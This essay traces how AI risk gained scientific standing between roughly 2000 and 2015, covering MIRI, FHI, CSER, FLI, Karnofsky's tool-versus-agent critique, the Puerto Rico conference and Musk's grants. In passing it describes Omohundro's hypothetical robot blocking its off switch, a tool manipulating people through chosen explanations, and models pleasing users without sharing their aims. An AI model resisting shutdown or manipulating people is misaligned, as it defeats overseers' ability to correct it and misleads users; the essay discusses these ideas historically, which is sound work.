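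Bengio's change of mind fits this well. A careful book by an eminent colleague did less to persuade him than a few months of using a chatbot, although the chatbot posed no danger to him and he mostly learned from it how soon more powerful machines might come. The history of deep learning fits too. In 2009 a professor told Krueger's undergraduate research programme that neural networks didn't work, and researchers in the field changed their minds because of a contest result that anyone could check. But these are a few cases whose outcomes were already known, and by looking further one could probably find a subject that became respectable through argument alone.

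### Was it reasonable to ignore the claim?

AI researchers may have done nothing wrong by keeping away. Scientists hear far more strange claims than they can examine, and most of these claims are false. Price accepts this, and thinks reputation traps are usually useful because they keep science stable. A researcher who ignored every alarming prediction that came without data or a worked-out theory would be right nearly every time.

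Burden and colleagues, who take AI risk seriously, call Martin Rees's 2003 scepticism about the singularity "perfectly reasonable", because the ideas he was judging had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. Rees's low opinion of the singularity's prophets in 2003 did not stop him from returning to the subject. When Price remarked to him in 2012 that some of the subjects their planned centre would study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey", Rees agreed and said that this was why the project was important.

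Scott Aaronson argued in 2008 that the singularity was far off. He later changed his views on AI risk, but defended his earlier position in a similar way, writing that a decade before, it was "far from obvious" that known methods would work so spectacularly with only faster computers and more data. He is right, since very few people expected it, and Yudkowsky did not expect it either.

Price answers that the standard of evidence should depend on what is at stake. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A ship's captain should take the risk of icebergs seriously unless he has a compelling reason to believe there are none ahead.

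This is a good principle for captains, but it is hard to apply to extinction. Suppose an idea deserves attention whenever

probability × loss > cost of looking into it.

If the whole human future is at stake, a prediction of doom deserves a hearing at almost any probability. Price's own record shows the difficulty. In 2015 he was hopeful about an Italian inventor's cold fusion reactor, but by 2019 he had to concede that the inventor had not delivered and that there was evidence of dishonesty. Some minimum probability seems necessary, and for cold fusion Price proposed a "generous" 5 per cent.

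AI risk would arguably have passed Price's threshold for serious attention. The most-cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey put the risk at 8 per cent on average, though the average might have been lower if the many who ignored the survey had replied. By Price's reasoning, the threshold should also be lower for extinction than for a new source of energy.

False alarms also do harm, which Price tends to play down. In March 1998 astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. The warning made headlines around the world, and they withdrew it the next day, but they had lost some of the public's trust. AI researchers had lost money and jobs after earlier excitement about their field, so they had good reason to dislike publicity of any kind.

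But researchers could have checked Omohundro's argument without frightening the public. A few of them could have read his paper and published their objections where their colleagues would see them. An individual who was busy with speech recognition in 2009 had no duty to do this. The leaders of the profession are harder to excuse, because they told the public that they were comfortable and never published their reasons.

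## Four organisations and what each did for the subject's standing

Before 2014 AI risk had no sponsor as large as Google, which funded cold fusion research, but it had a few small organisations. These were the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined them in 2014. The four shared many people but differed considerably in how they could help the subject's poor reputation.

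### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, with money from a couple named Brian and Sabine Atkins. He then began to worry that AI would be dangerous, and by the time the institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, it was concentrating on that danger. The institute never had much money. Its budget for 2009 was $541,080, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

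The institute's staff spent most of their time attracting supporters. They ran the annual summit, wrote for LessWrong and taught courses in rational thinking. Yudkowsky also wrote a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that won over a surprising number of mathematicians and programmers. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director soon after joining in September 2011, explained that a proper research team would need a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted mathematicians who cared about AI risk. The institute lacked the money and the mathematicians, and its outreach was meant to attract them.

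Most AI researchers paid no attention, though Russell and Norvig discussed Yudkowsky's work in their textbook. Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute, said that Moshe Looks, who led AGI work at Google, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn's account appears in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), an American organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good with a donation.

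### Karnofsky's critique

Tallinn was talking to Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders. In 2010 Karnofsky had written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But in May 2012, after people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it. He thought withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

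Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a vastly intelligent machine, that it had what looked like an airtight argument that the machine's goals were good for people, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. If the institute then switched the machine on, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, about cryptography, where experts, after decades of practice, still prove that a code is secure and later discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Even a correct proof might not help, because the machine could have a faulty picture of the world, or the programmers could have chosen goals whose consequences they had failed to foresee. Karnofsky's underlying objection was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

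Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool" as opposed to an "agent". His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but only displays them, leaving the driver to decide where to go. Both kinds of program use data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then takes that action, whereas a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. A tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because nobody has instructed it to increase the quantity. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that an AGI might do so too. People could then use it to work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theories obsolete.

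If Karnofsky was right, Omohundro's argument was much weaker. The chess robot blocks its off switch because it acts on its own calculations. The chess program Rybka, Karnofsky's example of a tool, could simply report the best move. Karnofsky pointed out that Omohundro had defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them, which assumed the point in dispute.

Karnofsky had heard three answers to this, and none convinced him. Some people told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He thought the rewriting could stop after a fixed number of rounds and leave a better tool. Others said that a tool would need to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could ask permission. Others said that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky found this plausible, but he doubted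 that anyone so reckless would wait for a theory of Friendly AI, and thought the remedy was to stop such people.

His last main objection was that the work was premature, "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Narrower programs might change the world beyond recognition before AGI arrived, or the distinction between an intelligent machine and a friendly one might disappear in practice. Programmers could judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only by whether it helped people, so their idea of intelligence already included helpfulness. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem irrelevant or meaningless.

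Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that advice can be dangerous too, especially when nobody can check it. If a program recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, doctors may have to trust the recommendation. Its designers could require it to explain itself, but then it would have to select explanations for their effect on people. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program truthfully replies that the patient is bound to die of it soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would require much the same experts as a safe agent.

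He also denied that most software waits for human approval before acting. Cars correct skids without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because a person would be too slow. Muehlhauser added that if the first six teams to build AGI made only tools, the seventh could still make an agent. Yudkowsky responded to the complaint that the institute had never discussed tools by saying that Minsky, Good and many others who had thought about dangerous machines had not proposed them either. He said that each critic had a different "obvious" solution, and the institute could not answer them all at once.

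Each side got something right. The first widely used chatbots mostly answered questions, much like Karnofsky's tools. Companies then turned the same kind of model into agents because agents are more useful, as Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser would have expected. But people have mostly learned to make these systems safer by testing and correcting real ones, as Karnofsky wanted. Hardly any of that work depends on a proof that a machine is friendly. His remark about Siri was also shrewd, because companies now train models partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. But a model can learn to please its users without sharing their aims, so the distinction he expected to vanish remains.

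### The charge of incompetence

Karnofsky criticised the institute more harshly than its arguments. He thought it should have won more impressive endorsements, considering how much was at stake if it was right. Its best-known supporters were Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and he suspected from their speeches that neither agreed with it about Friendly AI. The staff seemed to think they were unusually rational, and offered to train other people, but he saw no achievements to support that belief. When outsiders rejected their arguments, the staff tended to blame the outsiders' reasoning instead of improving the arguments.

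Karnofsky had also seen no satisfactory public account of the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, about 22 per cent of its budget for that year. Supporters told him the cause was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that Yudkowsky did too.

Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about "past organizational competence", or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. Two former employees had committed the theft. The institute had won judgments against both for the full amount and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. Muehlhauser had no management experience when he took over. He telephoned the institute's advisers, and most of them told him that nobody there had asked for their advice before.

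Anyone who came across AI risk through this institute and looked closely had grounds for doubt unrelated to science fiction. The theft can't have hurt the subject's standing with AI researchers who had never heard of it, however.

In December 2012 the institute sold its name, web address and summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley venture co-founded by Kurzweil, and a month later it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It now put more effort into mathematics, mainly through workshops. Notes of a conversation in October 2013, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), show that the work was still informal. Yudkowsky's next task was to write up a list of open problems in Friendly AI, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. A colleague was extending a workshop result from November 2012 about how a system could assign probabilities to mathematical statements,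 including statements about those same probabilities.

In 2014 Yudkowsky and five co-authors presented a paper on the prisoner's dilemma at a workshop attached to AAAI's annual conference. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They showed that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate safely if each does so only when it can prove that the other will. *Corrigibility*, presented at another AAAI workshop the next year, examined how to design a machine that would let its makers correct it or switch it off. It treated the problem of Omohundro's chess robot with definitions and proofs. Workshop papers carry less weight than those at the main conference, but AI researchers were at least likely to see them.

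### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder that had grown out of GiveWell. That September he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) that AI risk was one of the three. He gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

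In 2012 he had treated the lack of expert support as the most important fact about the institute. He assumed that computer scientists had strong objections to its views and weren't bothering to state them. The argument about tools was his best guess at those objections.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing the danger. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Karnofsky thought it made much the same case as the institute had, only more clearly, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, friends in the field told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. He did not see any AI researcher use his argument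 about tools. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results, and now thought it might make agents easier to build than tools.

Karnofsky is a better witness than most because he went looking for the experts' hidden objections and expected to find them. His findings agree with Krueger's memory that most people in Montreal had not thought about the question. They are still impressions from conversations in one city, many of them second-hand. He also shared a house with a former FHI researcher, although he thought his social circle had only a minor influence on his views. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so computer scientists' silence was much weaker evidence than he had supposed. He later joined the AI company Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*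 (2025) reports his view that humanity is handling the arrival of AGI "about as badly as possible".

### Oxford

James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and taken up futurism, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of the money funded Bostrom's institute, which was planned as a three-year project but lasted nineteen years. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough repeats the institute's legend that Bostrom happened to sit next to Martin at a dinner for donors.

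According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Martin's school at Oxford provided only £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or less than £200,000 a year. At first the institute had three paid researchers besides Bostrom. They needed other grants to pay the bills, so they could not work only on what they thought most important. Their first big project was a European study of the ethics of human enhancement. They published a great deal, including 40 journal papers by July 2007, but they considered some of it less relevant.

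AI was not yet a core part of the institute's research. When the AAAI panel began its work in 2008, Oxford had a few people who wrote about AI risk, but no university had a group that worked mainly on it. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks in general, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

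Oxford offered a respectable place to meet. Demis Hassabis spoke at the first AI conference held by Bostrom's institute, in January 2011, when DeepMind was only months old, and Stuart Russell gave the main address at another in September 2013. Muehlhauser, whose Singularity Institute competed with Bostrom's for donors, said that Oxford brought credibility, peer-reviewed papers and books from a university press. He thought the Singularity Institute's advantage was its freedom to hire people without the usual qualifications and try odd things, such as the fan fiction.

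Some people dismissed the institute's work despite its Oxford name. Sandberg recalls "sneers of derision" at many of its topics, and AI practitioners who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. Partly in response, his colleagues began to publish regularly at AI conferences. Sandberg worked there from 2006 and does not claim to be unbiased, but an academic from another department told Ough, a journalist, something similar. The academic had the impression that Oxford's philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

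Some of the trouble was administrative. The faculty cared about papers in leading journals, while Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and follow whatever looked important. Getting one small grant paid into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails, and his staff jokingly named that amount of effort "the Oxford". In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million, the largest donation the philosophy faculty had ever received. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg admits that he and his colleagues neglected university politics. In a 2021 resignation letter to Bostrom, his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom was putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

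### Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute and DeepMind

CSER had the most eminent founders. Martin Rees had been president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and Huw Price held a senior chair in philosophy at Cambridge. The third founder was Tallinn. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at FHI, did much of the work to set it up and became its first executive director. CSER's public launch in 2012 drew the "Terminator" headlines. Farquhar found that MIRI and FHI still did almost all the work on AI risk in 2014, so CSER can't have funded much of it in its first two years.

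The founders' names did help CSER gain access to influential institutions. In September 2014 Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh were in Berlin with Bostrom and Russell for a workshop at the German Foreign Ministry. But the workshop was about biological security, and there is little sign that AI researchers paid CSER much attention at this stage.

The Future of Life Institute came last, in March 2014. Its founders were Tallinn, the cosmologists Max Tegmark of MIT and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, who later became a research scientist at DeepMind. The actor Alan Alda chaired its opening event at MIT, where the panel included a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, two geneticists and an economist but no AI researcher. In January 2015 the institute gathered many leaders in AI at a conference, which was followed by an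 open letter and a programme of research grants.

Unlike the four organisations, DeepMind had founders who worried about AGI and were also good at building AI. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010. Legg told Alexander Kruel in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board to oversee Google's use of their technology. Google did not say who sat on it, so outsiders could not tell whether it did anything. The founders' concern had not yet produced much safety research, but it made it harder to say that only people ignorant of AI were worried.

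### What the groups could lend, and what they could not

Money for full-time posts probably did more for the subject's standing than famous founders. CSER had the more famous founders, but FHI had the staff and produced Bostrom's book. Oxford's name helped bring AI researchers to conferences, and it presumably helped Müller and Bostrom with their survey, though most of the leading researchers they wrote to did not answer. The Singularity Institute could attract speakers of Norvig's standing to its summit as early as 2007, but speakers could ignore the subject afterwards. Before 2014, none of the groups could offer an AI researcher a grant large enough to make switching to the subject worthwhile.

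All four also belonged to one small social world. Tallinn co-founded two of them and supported a third. FHI started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and LessWrong grew out of it. Open Philanthropy later gave millions to MIRI and FHI, and it also funded the magazine that published Ough's history, as the article acknowledges. Karnofsky posted his 2012 critique, the most thorough criticism of the institute, only on LessWrong, which the institute's founder had started. He believed that everyone who would be interested would see it there.

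In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a network of people who share moral convictions and ideas about what counts as knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Newcomers learn what to worry about from the same people who advise them on careers and judge their work. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence that its views are correct, because people who disagree tend to leave or never join.

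Much of what Ahmed and her colleagues describe developed after 2014, but Karnofsky had complained of the same habit in 2012, when he said that the Singularity Institute chose its staff, and the critics it listened to, from people who already shared its assumptions. This delayed its response to the tool argument, which many programmers would think of and which Karnofsky's friends in technical fields often found intuitive. If Yudkowsky had been writing for computer science journals, a reviewer would probably have made him answer it years earlier.

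The complaint about donors is less true of FHI's early years. Between 2005 and 2016, 60 per cent of its money came from Martin's school and another 20 per cent from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted help with weaknesses in its catastrophe models. Neither belonged to the LessWrong circle. FHI came to depend on one like-minded funder only later, when Open Philanthropy became its largest source of money.

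In the groups' defence, they had hardly anyone else to talk to. Sandberg notes that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a home in one discipline, and FHI began with none of these. Karnofsky came to think that successful machine-learning researchers had often lacked the time or inclination to consider the long-term dangers, and that the people he had once found overconfident had shown "genuine early insight". He was no longer disinterested, because his organisation was about to become their main funder, but he had been their most careful critic and his new view went against his own earlier predictions.

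The groups also made some effort to engage with outsiders. The Singularity Institute invited hostile journalists to speak at its events, and FHI invited AI researchers to Oxford and sent staff to their conferences. The groups' best answer to the charge of insularity is *Superintelligence*, because Bostrom worked on it for about five years and probably no computer science department would have paid him to do so.

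## What changed after 2014, and what caused it

Stuart Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away with the impression that most AI researchers had little interest in what would follow if they succeeded, according to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). In January 2015, many of the field's leaders signed an open letter asking for research on how to keep AI safe and beneficial. Possible causes of this change include the small groups that had argued about AI risk for years, progress in deep learning, the celebrities who took up the subject in 2014, and the money that followed.

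### From an art gallery to Puerto Rico

Russell and Peter Norvig ended the 1995 edition of their textbook with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. Russell took the question from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young critic asks a panel of literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls that by 2013 he was convinced that the issue of what happens if AI succeeds belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important one facing humanity.

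That November he tried out his ideas at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, before an audience of mostly retired people. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies in a catastrophe, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, aliens visit, or someone invents superintelligent AI. He chose superintelligent AI, because it could help people avoid the catastrophe, live forever and travel faster than light.

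In April 2014 the film *Transcendence* opened in America. In it, activists shoot a Berkeley professor of AI, whose mind is then uploaded to a computer and threatens to take over the world. Russell, who was also a Berkeley professor of AI, shrank down in his seat as he watched it. On 19 April he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article prompted by the film. In the version The Independent later printed, *Stephen Hawking*, the four wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but that doing so was potentially the worst mistake in history. They added that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes, CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI.

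Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018). In August Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he said that it was probably the biggest existential threat. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and a sceptical academic soon replied in The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right*. In January 2015 Bill Gates said that he agreed with Musk.

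FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, attended by about 80 people. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, thought it remarkable that Musk was on stage discussing an intelligence explosion, because such meetings had long belonged to "obscure academics". FLI published the open letter, with more than 150 signatures, on 12 January and announced Musk's gift of $10 million three days later. It awarded the first grants in July. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that did most to define the new field for machine-learning researchers, followed in June 2016.

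FLI's own staff date the change to these months. Conn (2015) wrote in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of 2015, "but that all changed quickly". FLI's *2015 A Year in Review* says that relatively few researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end.

Opinion had probably changed earlier than that. More than half of the most-cited researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 already gave a bad outcome at least a 15 per cent chance. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* also quotes Russell as finding that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public privately thought the field should take the issue very seriously. The conference seems to have changed what researchers would publicly endorse more than what they believed.

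### Machines that could see

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, wrote in slides for FLI that about five years after the panel, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had come to feel differently. He attributed this to a series of events, the main one being that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years.

Selman thought programs that could label photographs were relevant to worries about superintelligence because they supplied something older AI methods lacked. Researchers already had many good methods for reasoning, planning and search, but had developed them on the assumption that something else would describe the world to the machine. A planning program could work out how to clear a table if someone told it that there was a cup on the table, but it could not see the cup itself. Even the car that won the desert race in 2005, built by the team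 of panel member Sebastian Thrun, drove "blind" in Selman's view. Once neural networks could turn a picture into a list of objects, researchers could connect decades of older work to the real world, and Selman expected the combination to be a "game changer".

He also admitted that the field had not expected this. The core ideas about neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had moved on to other methods. Having misjudged what was possible, researchers had some reason to be less sure about which advances were still far away.

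Faster progress in AI fits the timing of the change. Deep learning began to win contests in 2012, and Russell and others spoke up in 2013 and 2014. In February 2014, Russell told GiveWell that the case for putting off the subject was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier, because progress had sped up. This explanation also fits the AAAI panel's report, in which the closest thing to a reason for comfort was that progress had been disappointing.

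But Selman had no count of the researchers who changed their minds, and his explanation is comfortable for the profession because it implies that researchers were justified in both their calm in 2009 and their concern in 2014. Better perception also doesn't affect Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off. The new systems changed how soon people expected such a robot.

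Progress in deep learning cannot have been enough by itself either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had done more than almost anyone to make neural networks work, and they saw the results first. If progress alone had caused the worry, they should have been among the first to worry. But none of them joined in the warnings in 2014, and Hinton and Bengio did so only in 2023. Progress seems to have made researchers more willing to listen to an argument that other people had already worked out.

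### Fame and money

Celebrities such as Hawking and Musk made the subject famous, but they cannot have started the change, because Russell was convinced before either had said much. Some researchers resented the attention. Krueger's colleagues, for instance, mocked the subject more openly after newspapers began covering it. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) described Bostrom's book as having an outsize effect on the discussion, which some would call fear-mongering.

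That resentment probably helped the open letter attract signatures. Tegmark had circulated it to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage made the field look bad. The letter was mild and four paragraphs long, so someone who believed Musk was talking nonsense could sign it to show the public that AI researchers were responsible.

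In GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they did not know to what extent the letter's signatories thought loss of control was a problem worth working on. If the signatories did think so, the staff saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without comment a letter whose accompanying research document discussed the problem. To the staff, that suggested that the people best placed to examine the problem were not examining it, which was also worrying. The argument is a little too convenient, since it makes either answer a reason for concern, but the staff were right that a signature was weak evidence of belief.

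The money came after the change of opinion, and partly because of it. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", Musk said in the announcement, which Robohub reprinted as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He said he was donating because he agreed with them.

The money changed what researchers could afford to do. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants. Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI reported in her slides, *AI Risk Why and How*, that they had asked for $100 million in total. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2006 that large sums would attract a rush of this kind. FLI planned to spend only about $6 million of Musk's donation, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Thirty-seven projects received funding.

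According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the institute's grants were the first set aimed explicitly at mainstream academics working on AI safety. The winners included Russell; Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions; and Thomas Dietterich, who proposed to build systems that could detect unfamiliar situations. Dietterich, who later declined to answer Grace's survey because he disliked its slant, could think the research worth doing without accepting the FLI founders' reason for funding it.

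Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. Deep learning, which had caused much of the new concern, was under-represented among the funded projects. Some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, perhaps because FLI had advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and a grant that small hardly justified a long application.

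### What the groups caused

The fame and the money were both connected to the dedicated groups. Moss (2014) pointed out when the *Transcendence* article appeared that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. Tegmark had also just co-founded FLI. Musk was another CSER adviser, according to CSER (2015), and announced his gift after attending FLI's conference. Daniel Dewey of FHI helped to run the grant competition. Board membership shows how the celebrities, the researchers and the donor came to be in touch with one another. It doesn't prove that the groups persuaded them, because eminent people often join a board when they already agree with its aims.

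Several outcomes came directly from the groups. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at FHI, and FLI organised the conference, drafted the letter and handed out the grants. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that FHI and CSER would share £1 million of the money. In 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of a larger institute, which the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* describes as a £10 million centre shared by Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. Huw Price, CSER's co-founder, was its academic director. Bostrom also won an advanced grant in 2015 from the European Research Council, a public funder with no connection to LessWrong.

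Deep learning would still have arrived without the groups, though they may have brought it forward slightly. DeepMind's founders met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, and worry about AI was one of Musk's reasons for helping to found the AI company OpenAI in December 2015. Some mainstream discussion of AI's dangers in the mid-2010s also seems likely without the groups, because Horvitz was planning his hundred-year study and Russell had been asking since before the Singularity Institute existed what would happen if AI succeeded.

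Without these groups, the discussion might well have been about something else. In 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed Russell about autonomous weapons, and he became a prominent campaigner for a ban, according to Time's *Stuart Russell*. There were obvious groups of people to take up weapons, jobs and privacy, but very few to take up the idea that a machine might do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal. When Russell explained that idea in public, he credited Omohundro and Bostrom. The groups probably brought the discussion of losing control of AI forward by several years and supplied most of its arguments, while progress in AI gave them an audience. Nobody can check this guess, but it explains why the same arguments got so little attention in 2008 and so much in 2014.

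### The people who disagreed

Rodney Brooks drew the opposite conclusion from Selman about the same progress. In *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*, a November 2014 essay, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing within the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real advances in one part of AI with the far larger task of building a mind with its own intentions. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

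Brooks was right that recognising a cat in a photograph involves no intentions, and Selman himself listed large gaps in what AI could do. One of his examples was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam". Any adult knows that "it" is the table, but no program in 2014 could reliably work that out. Language models could within a decade, and AI agents now finish long software projects. An agent that carries out a long plan can do damage without intending to, so if these agents still lack a lizard's intentions, as Brooks might say, then intentions matter less than he supposed.

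Andrew Ng, another member of the AAAI panel, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, quotes a version of the remark without naming Ng. It also quotes Etzioni, who spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought the dispute was really about religion.

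Ng's joke contains a serious argument about timing. Nobody can do useful work on overcrowding in Martian cities before they exist, and once they do, they will fill up slowly enough for people to notice. Russell answered that AI researchers were more like people planning to move the human race to Mars without asking what it would breathe. He also liked to recount how Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that hopes of getting useful energy out of atoms were "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report at breakfast in London the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a confident expert can turn out to be wrong within a day, but not how often that happens, since people remember Rutherford's mistake because it was so spectacular.

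Open Philanthropy looked for better objections. Its staff attended the Puerto Rico conference, wrote to senior computer scientists and read the replies to Bostrom's book on Edge.org, which they considered representative. They found the objections largely unconvincing, and agreed with Russell that many critics had attacked the wrong target, such as conscious machines driven by negative emotions. Open Philanthropy was already leaning towards funding the subject, but the replies are public, so readers can check its judgement of them.

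In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to show that the dispute was smaller than it looked. Journalists kept quoting Ng and LeCun and writing that real AI researchers were not worried. Alexander's response, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, listed a dozen eminent people who had made strong statements about a coming singularity, extreme risk or both. They included Russell, McAllester, Legg, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, and the late Turing and Good. People at MIRI and FLI helped Alexander with the piece.

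The list shows that some insiders were concerned too, but the people on it held different views. Hans Moravec was included because he expected robots to replace humanity, and he welcomed this. Sutton thought superintelligent machines would not be under human control and that trying to enslave them would make them enemies. Both believed in superintelligence, but neither was asking for what Yudkowsky wanted.

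Alexander's better argument was that the two sides proposed nearly the same thing. He wrote that the sceptics said AI was nowhere near human level and banning research would be idiotic, but that a few bright people should probably start on the problem, and that the worried said much the same. Even LeCun, who described the singularity as so distant that "we can write science fiction about it", added that people should still think about the risk and design precautions. Horvitz had told NPR in 2011 that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small.

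This was a fair description of 2015, though Alexander acknowledged a serious disagreement about whether AI might improve so suddenly that nobody would have time to react. The two sides agreed largely because the worried side was asking for little, and a few grants threatened nobody's work. Anthony Aguirre of FLI remembers the mood in Puerto Rico as positive and collegial, according to *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, a later magazine article. The mood was very different in March 2023, when FLI published another open letter, this time demanding an immediate pause in the most advanced AI research.

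### Making it engineering

Russell told GiveWell that the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two. They would then need a few years to publish a framework and some results, after which American government agencies might pay for a proper programme. He thought government money before that was conceivable but unlikely. A private donor ended up paying first, and the framework came afterwards.

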